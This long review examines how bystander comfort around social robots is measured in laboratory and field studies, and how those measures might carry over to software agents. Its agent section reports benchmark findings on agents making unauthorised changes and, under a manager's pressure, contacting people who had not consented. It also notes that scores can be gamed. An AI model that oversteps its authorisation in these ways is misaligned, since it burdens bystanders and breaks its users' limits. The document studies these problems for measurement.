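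Researchers guard against this by scoring success alongside comfort. Francis and colleagues include ordinary navigation measures in their recommended list so that social robots don't become worse at reaching their destinations. *Frozone* (2020) also reports a freezing rate, the share of attempts in which the robot gets stuck or wavers back and forth for more than ten seconds. A time limit is also necessary, since a robot could otherwise wait until everyone has left. In RESONATE the limit was 60 seconds, and the one successful run of SFM-DWA took 54.9 seconds.

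The comfort score depends on which runs it includes. Trepella and colleagues use all runs for their social measures, because the robot meets people whether or not it succeeds, but this rewards a robot that freezes at a safe distance. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) uses only successful runs and reports collisions and timeouts separately. A robot then gets no credit for freezing, but failing the difficult runs can still raise its comfort score, because those runs are left out.

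Suppose two robots each make ten runs through an empty corridor and ten past a person. The first completes all 20 and spends 10% of its time too close in the runs with a person, so its average is 5%. The second freezes whenever it sees someone and completes only the empty runs, so its average is 0% and its success rate is 50%. Ranking the robots by comfort would put the wrong one first, although a reader who also saw the success rates would notice the problem. Comparing the robots only on runs that both completed, as SocNavBench did, removes the second robot's false advantage. The two would then tie at 0%, since none of the shared runs had a person in them.

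Learned and causal scores can also be gamed, especially when the same model is used both to steer the robot and to score it. Liang and colleagues had their model replace the robot's planned movement whenever predicted competence was low. In runs with obstacles, predicted competence rose from 74% to 88%. Some of the improvement was real, because the robot also took more direct paths and stood still less. But in some cases the model steered the robot close to a wall or straight towards one. This did not lower the score because the model does not include walls, and it does not include pedestrians either.

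## What do field studies find that laboratory studies miss?

Most of the ratings in the studies so far come from people who had agreed to take part. They knew a robot would be there, and many had been told where to walk. Someone on a pavement hasn't agreed to take part and may not have noticed the robot yet. Pelikan and colleagues mention that researchers have repeatedly called for studies in the "real world". Such studies find reactions that laboratory studies miss, but researchers have much less control over the encounter and often can't say what caused a reaction.

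### What each setting controls

| Setting | What researchers control | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or video | Everything the participant sees, including dangerous driving | Physical presence, and often sound |
| Scripted encounter | Speed, distance and the person's route | The person's own choice of path, and surprise |
| Laboratory with free movement | The room, the robot and the task | Everyday errands and uninvited people |
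| Field study with the researchers' own robot | How the robot behaves | Who comes by, and why |
| Field study of commercial robots | When and where to watch | A planned comparison between robot behaviours |

In the corridor experiments in Eindhoven, researchers could measure how comfort rises with distance because they controlled how far from each person the robot passed. On a street, people whom a robot passes at 50 cm may be on a narrower pavement, in more of a hurry or more curious about the robot than those it passes at 130 cm, and any of these could explain a difference in comfort.

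Letting participants move freely makes a laboratory study only partly realistic. In the experiment with 105 people, for instance, participants chose their own paths, but the researchers gave them their errand. Waiting for a robot probably annoys them less than it would annoy someone with a train to catch.

### Simulated and filmed encounters

The cheapest way to collect ratings is to show people a robot on a screen. *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared four groups of 40 people to find out how much this changes the ratings. One group met a wheeled robot in a university laboratory, and another steered an avatar through a simulation of the same room. The other two groups watched first-person recordings of the real or the simulated encounters. In the first task, people followed the robot around the room, and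 in the second, it led them to pictures in which they had to count objects.

All four groups rated the robot on the Robotic Social Attributes Scale and the Perceived Social Intelligence scales. Discomfort did not differ significantly between real and simulated encounters, or between taking part and watching, but this doesn't prove that ratings from a screen can replace ratings from real encounters. In the second task, people who met the robot rated their discomfort at 2.06 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.71 for people who watched videos of these encounters. Judging by the published standard errors, the true difference could be anything from zero to about 0.7 points. In the first task, discomfort was higher among people who watched the simulation than among people who met the robot (2.47 against 2.17). Because the two differences run in opposite directions, researchers have no simple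 correction for ratings from a screen.

Other answers did differ. In the first task, people thought the simulated robot was better at understanding others than the real one (2.56 against 2.23 out of 5), but slightly less competent. They also found the simulated encounters more frustrating (2.21 against 1.68 out of 7). For frustration, people rated how irritated, stressed and annoyed they had been, which is closer to the usual definition of comfort than the discomfort scale, whose words describe the robot. But that rating covered both tasks, so some of the annoyance may have come from the keyboard or the survey.

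The participants were following the robot or working with it, so they were users rather than bystanders. Those who met the real robot were local volunteers, while the other three groups came from an online platform, so some differences between the groups may be due to differences between the people in them. The real encounters also took place in a laboratory, so Tsoi and colleagues compared laboratory encounters with substitutes for them and did not test encounters on the street.

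Viewpoint may matter too. In *Point of View* (2026), people rated identical robot paths for sociability and disturbance from different perspectives. *Point of View* notes that people encounter robots in the first person, but studies rarely test navigation methods from this view because live experiments are hard to arrange. Tsoi and colleagues recorded all their videos in the first person, which may be one reason the discomfort ratings stayed fairly close.

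A robot's physical presence also affects what people do. Tsoi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people left more space around a robot in the room than around one on a live video link. Thresholds for personal space should therefore come from encounters with physically present robots.

### Who takes part, and what they know

University laboratories mostly attract people who are young, healthy and willing to spend half an hour with a robot. Tsoi and colleagues required participants who met the real robot to be able to stand and walk comfortably for 20 to 30 minutes. The requirement was reasonable for the tasks, but it excluded many of the people who find it hardest to get out of a robot's way.

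Leaving the laboratory doesn't solve this problem if researchers bring their own participants and tell them what to do. Silva, Oliinyk and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Perceptions and Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, call their method "controlled in-the-wild". In Ecuador, 31 people met a waiter robot in a university office or hallway, and in the UK 23 people met TIAGo, a general service robot. Most of them were students. The researchers told them where to walk and asked them to adjust their speed, for example to walk more slowly. Both robots moved at 0.22 m/s, about a sixth of normal walking pace.

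Interviews and group discussions brought out details that a rating would have missed. One person in Ecuador forgot about the robot while talking to a friend, and another had to step back to let it pass. Someone in the UK found it scary when the robot was behind them and felt an urge to check.

Seven of the 31 people in Ecuador (23%) and nine of the 23 in the UK (39%) said that the robot had negatively affected their personal space. National culture may not explain the difference, because the robots were also different, the British office was smaller, and most British participants answered in groups, where one person's complaint may prompt another's.

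Novelty can raise or lower ratings. Twelve people in the Ecuadorian study and four in the British one had no experience of robots. One person in Ecuador was nervous for that reason, while someone in the UK was excited to see what the robot would do. Researchers can't tell from a session of about half an hour which reactions would last. They would need to bring the same people back over several weeks.

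Familiarity causes the opposite problem. Like the developers in the anecdote from Francis and colleagues, office staff who share a corridor with a robot for months might learn to keep out of its way without realising they were doing so. Their paths would then look undisturbed because the detour had become routine. Researchers should therefore report how often participants have met the robot before, and analyse newcomers and regulars separately.

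### Surprise in a shopping mall

In *Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot*, Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2014) tested a 1.2 m tall humanoid robot on both instructed participants and unsuspecting shoppers in the same shopping mall corridor. They compared two ways of steering it. An efficient method searches for the fastest collision-free path, assuming that people will keep walking as they are. A humanlike method imitates how pedestrians avoid one another and turns aside much earlier.

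Twenty-five participants with an average age of 23 walked towards the robot from 18 m away, once with each method. They felt significantly less obstructed and better able to keep their pace with the humanlike method, and rated the robot higher overall. The smallest distance between robot and participant averaged 0.87 m with the humanlike method and 0.76 m with the efficient one, a difference of only 11 cm.

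The robot then drove among shoppers for two hours with each method. Two people watched the video and judged the robot's encounter with everyone who came within 5 m of it. They classed an encounter as unsafe if the person seemed to feel in danger and suddenly changed speed or direction, for instance by jumping aside. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89. Of the 168 encounters with the efficient method, 6 were unsafe (3.6%), compared with none of the 160 with the humanlike method.

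In the researchers' experience, people who jump aside have usually noticed the robot only after it has come quite close. A participant who starts 18 m away and expects a robot will hardly ever be surprised like this. A small study could also miss these reactions by chance. If participants jumped aside as often as the shoppers did, a study with 25 passes would still have a 40% chance of recording none.

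The evidence that the humanlike method prevents these reactions is weaker. The published *p*-value is 0.03, but with one fewer incident it would have been about 0.06. Each method had only one two-hour test, so a different mix of shoppers could explain part of the difference. Even with no incidents in 160 encounters, the true rate could be almost 2%.

The judges also looked only for alarm, so they would have counted a shopper as safe if he stepped aside calmly but resented it. In one scene, a group had to part to let the robot through, which pedestrians seldom do for each other.

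### A robot that never gives way

In *Perceived Appropriateness*, Zhou (2025) of Delft University of Technology studied how people respond to a robot that makes no effort to avoid them. In the summer of 2022, two observers took a low, wheeled, 50 kg robot to a former navy base in Amsterdam that is now open to the public. One steered it by remote control from up to about 10 m away while trying not to look like its driver. The robot drove at 1 m/s and went around objects but not people, stopping only when someone was within 50 cm in front of it. The other observer filled in a form for every conflict, meaning a situation in which the robot and a person would collide unless one changed speed or direction.

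In more than 30 hours, researchers recorded 427 conflicts between people and a robot. People gave way in 97% of them, usually fairly early, and the robot had to stop in only 13 conflicts.

Many of these people would be unlikely to appear in a laboratory study. Cyclists were involved in 71 conflicts and kept more distance than people on foot. Older people gave way later than younger ones on narrow paths, but earlier on wide ones. People standing still were the least willing to move. The robot had to stop in 5 of the 14 conflicts with them, compared with 8 of the other 413. In about 9% of conflicts, people did something to the robot on purpose, such as blocking its way, jumping over it or filming it. Zhou thinks novelty explains part of this.

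Some observations complicate the use of distance as a proxy for comfort. People with prams passed closer to the robot than others and looked at it for longer. The observers thought these people expected the robot to move, though there were only seven such cases. In follow-up interviews, people who felt strongly that the robot should change its behaviour had tended to pass very close to it. Pedestrians may therefore leave a small gap as a way of objecting to the robot, but an intrusion count would treat the gap as the robot intruding on them. Because the evidence is limited, Zhou presents these patterns as leads for further research.

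The 32 interviews, with 60 people in total, also show that the findings depend heavily on the question asked. Most people were positive about the encounter, using words like "strange", "interesting" and "nice", and people mentioned discomfort in only 5 interviews. But when the interviewer asked whether the robot should adapt, at least one person clearly said yes in 11 interviews, and the answers in 14 more fell between yes and no. A researcher could therefore have counted 5 bad encounters by asking only about discomfort, or as many as 25 by asking only about adaptation.

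The observers used forms instead of video to record encounters, which protected people's privacy but means nobody can go back and check what happened. When both observers recorded the same 20 conflicts, they always agreed on whether people gave way, but they agreed on facial expressions in only 9. The robot always ignored people, so the study has no comparison condition and can't show how many would have stepped aside for a more considerate robot or for a person pulling a trolley.

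### Counting reactions on a pavement

Commercial delivery robots let researchers observe how pedestrians react to machines they may already be used to. *Navigating Shared Space* (Marohn, 2025) records 25 encounters with Serve Robotics robots in West Hollywood. Eleven people veered, five slowed or stopped, and nine did not visibly react. Two of those who veered moved more than 3 m to the side. Marohn reports that in crowded places, people often moved into the street or closer to the buildings to get around the robot and other pedestrians.

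Marohn describes the study as preliminary and calls for a larger one. If the 25 encounters were a random sample, the true share of people who react would lie between 45% and 80%. The results for narrow pavements, dense crowds and fast robots are even less certain, because the paper gives percentages without the number of people in each group. It also describes 64% of pedestrians as neutral, although only nine of the 25 did not react. The share who veered, slowed or stopped was 64%, so the author may have mixed up the two groups.

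The field studies in the mall, in Amsterdam and in West Hollywood also define an encounter differently.

| Study | Whom the researchers counted | Encounters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mall, efficient method | Everyone within 5 m | 168 | 3.6% reacted with sudden avoidance |
| Mall, humanlike method | Everyone within 5 m | 160 | None reacted with sudden avoidance |
| Amsterdam | People on a collision course with the robot | 427 | 97% gave way |
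| West Hollywood | Pedestrians whose encounter the researcher recorded | 25 | 64% veered, slowed or stopped |

These percentages can't show which robot was the most considerate. Someone who walks past 4 m away adds to the mall total and lowers its rate of sudden reactions, but would not appear in the Amsterdam figures. The Amsterdam percentage is high partly because, by definition, it includes only people who would otherwise have collided with a robot that did not yield.

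Only the mall study compared two robot behaviours, and none of these studies reports how people walked without a robot present. Observing the same pavement at the same time of day without the robot would show how often people swerve or step into the street anyway. This is probably the most practical baseline for a commercial robot, because researchers can't change how it drives.

Field researchers must also decide whether to tell people about the study. People who know they are being watched may behave differently, but those who don't know have had no chance to refuse. This was why Zhou avoided video, and the site in Amsterdam is marked as a field laboratory at every entrance. Marohn filmed pedestrians "with notified consent" but doesn't say whether they knew about the filming before they met the robot. Shiomi and colleagues filmed uninstructed shoppers, and could hardly have recorded genuine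 surprise if they had asked everyone first.

### Delivery robots in Chicago

People sometimes put their objections to robots on record without a researcher asking. Chicago's City Council approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022. According to the radio company Audacy, Coco Robotics began operating in the city in 2024 and Serve Robotics in September 2025. People monitor Coco's robots at all times, while Serve's mostly drive themselves.

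*Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries* (Jordan, 2025) reported that thousands of people had signed a petition to pause the trial by December 2025. Their reasons included alleged crashes and blocked pavements. The organisers counted more than 3,600 names from over 55 postcodes on 17 February 2026, according to the petition's website, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*. Audacy later reported more than 3,700.

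The petition's organisers want a pause until the city publishes its findings on safety and on access for disabled people, considers the effect on local jobs at a public hearing, and sets clear rules. 404 Media, a technology news site, describes it as a call for a ban. Someone who signed may want the robots gone or only want to see the city's data first.

In the 1st Ward, Alderman Daniel La Spata invited residents to a meeting with both companies, which wanted to operate in more of the ward. Residents asked about accessibility, data collection and pedestrian safety. His office then circulated an online survey. Futurism's *You've Been Served* reports that about 500 people responded and nearly 83% strongly disagreed with the expansion. La Spata has since said the companies will not expand there.

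Other reactions in Chicago were milder. Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward had been a testing ground for the robots, mentioned only "a handful of questions from residents", some about crowded pavements, in Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). After two crashes within a week, *Government Technology* quoted a man whose security camera had recorded one of them. He said the robots did not really bother him, although he thought the companies had some problems to solve.

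Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the company was open to talking with concerned residents and answers every email. The two city departments responsible for the trial said they were monitoring safety, mobility and the use of pavements and crossings.

Accessibility came up in both the petition and the ward meeting. Zhou also mentions an earlier incident in which delivery robots blocked a wheelchair user. A laboratory study that admits only people who can walk comfortably cannot detect this kind of problem. Such an incident may be the most serious thing a robot does all day, but it would hardly change an average over several hundred pedestrians.

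### Petitions, surveys and polls as evidence

Chicago has about 2.7 million residents, so 3,700 signatures represent about 0.14% of them. Many of the rest have never met a delivery robot or heard of the petition, so not signing doesn't mean they are content. Those who signed may not have felt uncomfortable near a robot either, since signing requires a name and a postcode but doesn't require having encountered one.

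The ward survey let people express support as well as opposition, but respondents still selected themselves. If the 500 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 3 percentage points. Self-selection could cause a much larger error. If half of the residents strongly opposed the expansion and were five times as likely to respond as the other half, the survey would show 83% strongly opposed. An average Chicago ward has roughly 55,000 residents, so fewer than one in a hundred responded, and a fivefold difference is quite possible at such a low response rate.

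Complaints also lack a count of encounters. Conway may have received few questions because the robots behaved well in his ward, because few people met them, or because people who minded did not write to him. Shiomi and colleagues knew the number of encounters, so they could compare six incidents in 168 encounters with none in 160. Chicago would need a similar count for each ward, and even then the number of complaints would depend on how likely annoyed people are to complain.

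The operators may be able to provide such a count from their robots' cameras. 404 Media reported that Serve gave the Los Angeles police footage from one of its robots in 2023, so at least some encounters were recorded. But counting pedestrians this way would again mean using footage of people who never agreed to take part in a study.

Polling randomly chosen residents would reduce self-selection, although some would still decline to answer. The main weakness is that many respondents may never have walked past a robot and would be judging only the idea of one. Pollsters asking about comfort should therefore first ask respondents when they last met a robot and what happened, then report the answers of people who have met one separately from those of people who haven't.

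It should also separate comfort from opinions about policy. Someone may oppose the robots because of jobs or data collection without ever feeling uneasy near one, while another person may dislike walking past them but still want the service to continue. The ward survey covered only expansion, so its results can't distinguish these people from each other or from a pedestrian who had to step into the road.

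Self-selected reports are more useful for finding out what to measure. If several residents report that robots block a particular kerb ramp, researchers can watch that ramp and count how often robots block it and how many people are affected. They can then reproduce the situation with volunteers, including wheelchair users, to find out what the robot should have done.

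## Which of these measures could be applied to software agents?

Each measure of comfort around robots depends on information available in a corridor or laboratory. Counting intrusions requires a boundary around the person, and scoring the robot's path requires a direct route for comparison. Measuring how far a robot displaces someone requires a record of that person's movements and a baseline, and a questionnaire requires someone to ask. With software agents, much of this information may be missing. If a man's agent gets him an earlier dental appointment, he has a log of what the agent did, but he knows little about the receptionist and nothing about the patient who later found no free slot.

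The table pairs each robot measure with its closest counterpart for software agents. The pairings are a proposal. Some of the counterparts are existing ways to evaluate agents, but apparently nobody has tested whether they track the comfort of the people affected.

| Robot measure | What it needs | Counterpart for an agent | Does the agent's setting supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion count | A boundary | Breaches of a stated limit, such as one unsolicited contact per person | Only where someone has set a limit |
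| Path irregularity of the robot | A direct route to the goal | Needless actions and retries | Usually, from the agent's own log |
| Displacement of the bystander | A tracked bystander and a baseline | Extra work or delay for other people | Seldom |
| Questionnaire | Someone to ask | The same, with recipients | Only for people the researcher can reach |
| Learned metric | Many ratings | A model trained on ratings from people affected | Not so far |

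### Breaches of a limit

Messages involve no physical distance, so an intrusion count can be applied to software agents only if a rule replaces the radius. The rule might allow one unsolicited contact per person, or only contact with people who have agreed to it. The other data needed for the count are in the agent's log, which records whom the agent wrote to and when.

Violations can be counted only where there is a rule. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Each task has three versions, which state the limits formally, casually, or not at all. Actions that violate the stated limits are permitted in the version that states none. If such an action affected somebody, it would affect them equally in all three versions, but it would count as a violation only in the two that state limits.

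The closest existing match to an intrusion count comes from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes that the user has authorised. If *W* is the set of changes the agent made and *A* is the authorised set, the unauthorised changes are

*CD* = *W* \ *A*

meaning everything in *W* that is not in *A*. (*CD* stands for collateral damage.) A program reads both sets from the records, so nobody has to interpret what the agent wrote. Across 11 language models, 15.2% of runs contained at least one unauthorised change, and in 7.6% such a change was visible to outsiders. Many of these runs would have passed an ordinary test, since 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also contained an unauthorised change.

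Listing what is allowed has a practical advantage over listing what is forbidden. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that evaluators can't list in advance every way a task can go wrong, so a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps.

However, the list in SABench contains the user's permissions, which can differ from what bystanders want. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting that includes partners from outside the company. If the agent tells the partners the new time, that counts as a breach because the user didn't ask for it, although the partners would probably rather be told than turn up at the old time. The researchers describe the result as a measure of compliance with authorisation rather than of harm.

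Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, use a similar boundary to test their own company's assistant in a simulated world. In some tasks the user says something ambiguous, such as "see what Dana thinks" about an unfinished draft. If the agent emails Dana without asking, and the user would have said no, the run counts as a violation. Each of these tasks has a matching version in which the user says yes, and the run fails unless the agent sends the email. Whether emailing Dana is a violation or a requirement therefore depends on the user's permission, and the score doesn't account for what she thinks of the email.

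A limit that protects the recipient is better suited to measuring bystander comfort, and the law sometimes provides one. Under Hong Kong law, a company needs people's consent before it uses their personal data for direct marketing. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated an asset management firm there with 415 invented contacts. In one version of the data, only 14 contacts were eligible for the firm's quarterly update, which was meant only for clients who were professional investors and had consented. In each run, a manager sent the agent six messages pressing it to reach more people. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions included the eligibility conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they did not.

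The largest run reached 220 people. At most 14 of them met every condition, so by the firm's own rules there were at least 206 breaches. But the paper also reports that 131 of the 220 had no demonstrable consent, and consent is the condition that most directly protects the recipient. One run therefore gives a breach rate of 94% or 60%, depending on the limit. (The paper's abstract gives 94% as the share without consent, which does not fit its count of 131.)

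Voroshilov also separates searching for ineligible people from contacting them. Even when its instructions included the conditions, the agent searched beyond the permitted group in every run under sustained pressure. A search doesn't disturb anyone, so a measure of comfort should count only the contacts. The searches resemble a robot heading towards someone it may still avoid, and could serve as an early warning of unwanted contact.

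A limit on each sender can also miss a burden that many senders create together. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 proposed code changes that the maintainers of open-source projects had flagged as low-value AI output. At least half of the contributors had submitted only one, which would have kept them within a limit of one contact per sender, yet a single project had received 454. Researchers would have to measure the burden on a recipient by adding up contacts from all agents, and only the recipient's side can log these.

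### Needless actions and retries

An agent's counterpart to a robot's winding path is the number of steps it takes beyond those the task requires, such as repeated searches or failed attempts. These extra steps are easy to count from the log, but they mostly waste the user's time and money, and the receptionist won't notice how many times the agent consulted the man's calendar.

Retries illustrate the difference between inefficiency and burden. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) make some of an agent's actions return an error that does not reveal whether the action took effect. They distinguish a retry that repeats the action from one that the agent sends without checking whether the first attempt worked, but that has no second effect. If the action is sending an email, the recipient gets two copies in the first case and one in the second, although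 the log shows one retry in both.

Counting steps can also penalise an agent for being considerate, as path irregularity penalises a robot for going around a conversation. If an agent gets an unclear error when sending an email, it can check its sent mail before trying again. When the first email was lost, this takes three steps, while resending without checking takes two. The agent that doesn't check therefore looks more efficient, even though it risks sending someone the same message twice.

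Some evaluations score efficiency entirely from the agent's side. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated shop for a year, divides profit by the number of actions and scores bargaining by how far the agent pushes a price down. An agent can score well on both even if its long haggling wears out a supplier. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether a negotiating agent is loyal to its user and keeps the user's secrets. The other party's finances follow a fixed formula, so the agent cannot wear that party out.

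Needless actions burden others when they use up a shared resource. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a badly configured agent that checks prices by sending millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing the service for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but can't tell whose agent is causing it. The slowdown would be a better measure of this burden than the number of queries, because a larger service might handle the same traffic without anyone noticing.

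### Extra work and delay

For a software agent, the closest equivalent of displacement is the work or delay that the agent imposes on others. If person *i* spends time *t*ᵢ on a matter because of the agent, and would have spent *u*ᵢ without it, the extra work for *n* people is

*B* = (*t*₁ − *u*₁) + (*t*₂ − *u*₂) + … + (*t*ₙ − *u*ₙ)

The result is negative when the agent saves someone time, for example if its messages take the receptionist four minutes and a phone call from the man would have taken five. The other patient spends no extra minutes but may wait a week longer for an appointment, so delay needs a separate figure.

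Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe another kind of loss, in which an assistant that helps its user reduces a bystander's power to influence what happens next. They found this effect in 27% to 96% of the simulated grid worlds they generated, depending partly on the assistant's objective and abilities. Researchers can calculate what each party is still able to do in a small grid, but nobody could list all the options that the other patient lost when the Thursday slot was taken.

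Extra work seems the closest match in meaning, because a person who does it gives way to the agent much as a pedestrian gives way to a robot, but it is also the hardest measure to log. The records in Raskin and colleagues include when each proposed change was opened and closed, its size, and the number of comments, but not how long anyone spent reading it. Maintainers typically closed the flagged changes within three days, mostly without giving a reason. A maintainer who studied the code for 40 minutes before closing the change without comment leaves the same record as one who closed it at a glance. A short discussion doesn't prove that little work was involved, either. According to *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), bug reports that originate with AI receive less follow-up, which could mean that they are easy to deal with or that maintainers ignore them.

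A baseline is sometimes available. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares maintainers who had started working with an AI code reviewer with others who had not yet started. The late starters indicate how the workload would have changed without the reviewer. Once they started working with it, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per proposed change, and 10% more proposed changes. These figures come closer to measuring displacement than a simple before-and-after comparison would, but they count items instead of minutes, and some of the additional changes may have been welcome.

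*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that people who use AI to find security bugs report how much time maintainers spent reviewing the results. It also proposes measuring the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Both would require maintainers to record their hours, which would add to the workload being measured.

### An invented example with two agents

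The following numbers are invented. Agent A looks for bugs in open-source software and sends 60 reports to 40 volunteer maintainers, each of whom gets at least one. Twenty of the 60 reports breach a limit of one contact per person. Twelve of the 60 are valid. If every report takes 20 minutes to check, the maintainers spend 16 hours on the 48 invalid ones. Agent B sends 45 reports to 15 maintainers, and 36 are valid.

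| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the one-contact limit | 20 | 30 |
| Time spent on invalid reports | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| The same, per maintainer | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time spent on all reports | 20 hours | 15 hours |
| The same, per maintainer | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Valid reports per hour of checking | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Agent A is more considerate by the breach count, and Agent B by the time wasted on invalid reports. Most maintainers would probably prefer three reports that are nearly all real to one that is probably worthless. But Agent B's reports take each maintainer it contacts an hour, twice as long as Agent A's. Whether that hour is a burden depends on what would have happened without the agent. If somebody else would have reported the same bugs a week later, the agent has only made the work arrive sooner, but if nobody would have found them,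 it has created work that a volunteer may or may not be glad to have.

The breach count also doesn't show how the contacts are distributed. Agent A would have 20 breaches if 20 maintainers got two reports each and the other 20 got one, but also if one maintainer got 21 and the other 39 got one each. Researchers should therefore report the largest number of contacts per person along with the total. The minimum distance from a robot is useful for the same reason, because an average can hide a close approach.

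The flat 20 minutes is the weakest assumption. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a mathematical model of schemes that pay people for finding security flaws, makes a similar assumption but acknowledges that dismissing an obviously worthless report takes less work than verifying a real finding. Well-written false reports can take longer to dismiss. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is now deciding whether a well-structured report describes a real vulnerability, rather than spotting obviously flawed ones, and *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) mentions maintainers who spend hours disproving credible but false claims.

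The ranking by wasted time can flip as a result. If Agent A's invalid reports are so bad that each takes only two minutes to reject, they take 1.6 hours in total, while Agent B's nine take nine hours if they are convincing enough to need an hour each. A report may also be a greater burden when more are already waiting, because a maintainer with a full queue has to postpone something else to review it. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), developers describe projects that receive more AI contributions than they can review.

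Both measures can be gamed. Agent A could avoid all 20 breaches by combining each maintainer's reports into one long message, but the maintainers would have just as much to check. An agent that sends nothing scores perfectly on both measures, so evaluations also need to score success, as they do for robots. In SABench, instructing three models to ask for confirmation first reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

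### Asking recipients

Questionnaires need the fewest changes, provided the researcher can reach the recipient. The receptionist can rate how much the agent's messages disturbed her work, much as a passer-by can rate a robot. But if she first learns from the questionnaire that an agent sent the messages, she may rate her reaction to that discovery rather than to the messages.

Asking an agent's users gives a different answer from asking the people it contacts, even when both are the same kind of person. In *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026), 2,617 users of a dating platform viewed mock-ups of an agent that chats with matches on a user's behalf. They rated how willing they would be to use such an agent and how willing they would be to deal with someone else's. Using one was more acceptable to 40.7% of them, while 2.1% found dealing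 with someone else's more acceptable. An operator who surveyed only the people who deploy such agents would overestimate how welcome the messages are.

The respondents had volunteered through a prompt in the app, and they judged pictures of a feature rather than a message that had interrupted them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) similarly asks people in the US and the UK about hypothetical encounters with AI campaigners. These surveys have the same weakness as ratings of filmed robots, because people are judging an encounter they are not in.

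Asking recipients about real contacts burdens them in a way that a corridor survey mostly avoids. If one question takes a minute, asking it about all 60 of Agent A's reports takes another hour of volunteers' time. A separate email asking whether the agent's breaches of the limit mattered would also breach the limit itself, because it would be a second unsolicited contact. Putting a single optional question at the end of the report avoids the extra email, though some maintainers won't answer and others may give a favorable answer out of politeness. Researchers could also survey only a random sample of recipients.

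### Who judges the effects?

A learned metric for agents would need training examples that each pair a record of what the agent did to someone with that person's rating of it. Existing evaluations that score effects on other people use judgements from sources other than the people affected.

In *ManagerBench*, by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025), a model has to choose between an option that reaches a business goal but harms people and a safe one that misses the goal. Twenty-five annotators compared the options and mostly agreed with the researchers about which was more harmful, though they were imagining the harm to others. The researchers left out of their main test the domains and types of harm that the annotators found only mildly harmful. The remaining scenarios involve harms such as injury or legal trouble, so a model could do well on the test and still waste people's time.

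*DiscernBench* (2026) prompts a language model to judge whether granting a reasonable-sounding request would cause hidden harm to a stakeholder. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) sorts the effects of manipulated web agents by whether they fall on the user, a seller or the platform, and also uses a language model to label the results. *SEAM* (2026) uses logs instead of a judge to determine whether an agent took a harmful action in tasks involving everyday hazards, such as allergies or medicines that don't mix. It runs on isolated machines, so the agent's actions can't affect anyone.

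| Evaluation | What it counts | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Changes the user had not authorised | A fixed list, which three annotators audited |
| Voroshilov | Contact with ineligible people | Legal and company rules |
| Olieslagers and colleagues | Actions the user had not agreed to | The user's stated intent, with language models for unclear cases |
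| Yang and colleagues | A bystander's loss of influence | Calculation in a simulated world |
| Simhi and colleagues | Choices that avoid harming people | The scenario's design, which 25 annotators checked |
| *DiscernBench* | Hidden harm to stakeholders | A language model's judgement |
| *Who Pays the Price?* | Harm to users, sellers and platforms | A language model's judgement |
| *SEAM* | Actions that create everyday hazards | Logs |

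None of these verdicts comes from a person whom an agent had affected. A metric trained on them would predict verdicts based on a rulebook or given by a spectator or another model. The spectators' instructions can make their verdicts differ even more from those of affected people. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asks people to compare videos of agents cleaning up after a mistake, and tells them to ignore attempts that failed. That is sensible for judging the clean-up, but an agent that phones somebody before its attempt fails has still interrupted that person.

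Researchers who study assistants do consider people other than the main user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* and recorded 123 roles that these people had in risky situations. Only 23 of the roles were indirect, such as that of a person whose details were in the user's mailbox. Another 41 belonged to people who communicated with the user through the assistant, whom they class as directly involved. Most of these 41 would probably count as bystander roles in the sense used for robots, which would bring the bystander share to about half. Many of the risks concern privacy or confusion about who said what, but an assistant can avoid both and still take up too much of somebody's time.

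A fairly small study could first test whether these measures transfer to software agents. Maintainers who volunteer would receive reports from two agents in random order, without knowing which agent wrote each one. They would time themselves from opening each report to deciding on it, then rate how much they minded it. Researchers could then check whether the ratings correlate with the number of contacts, the minutes spent on invalid reports, or neither. Volunteers are likely to be more patient than most maintainers, so the ratings would be better for comparing the measures than for setting a limit.

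## What has been measured when the people affected were remote?

Some projects that contacted many people over the internet produced counts of how those people reacted. In the earliest of these cases, researchers probed nearly every address on the internet. Others sent automated emails to websites, and a widely used software project has been receiving AI-written reports of security flaws. The scans and emails didn't involve a language model, but a program still contacted strangers who hadn't asked to hear from it, so measuring the effects raises much the same problems as it does for a software agent.

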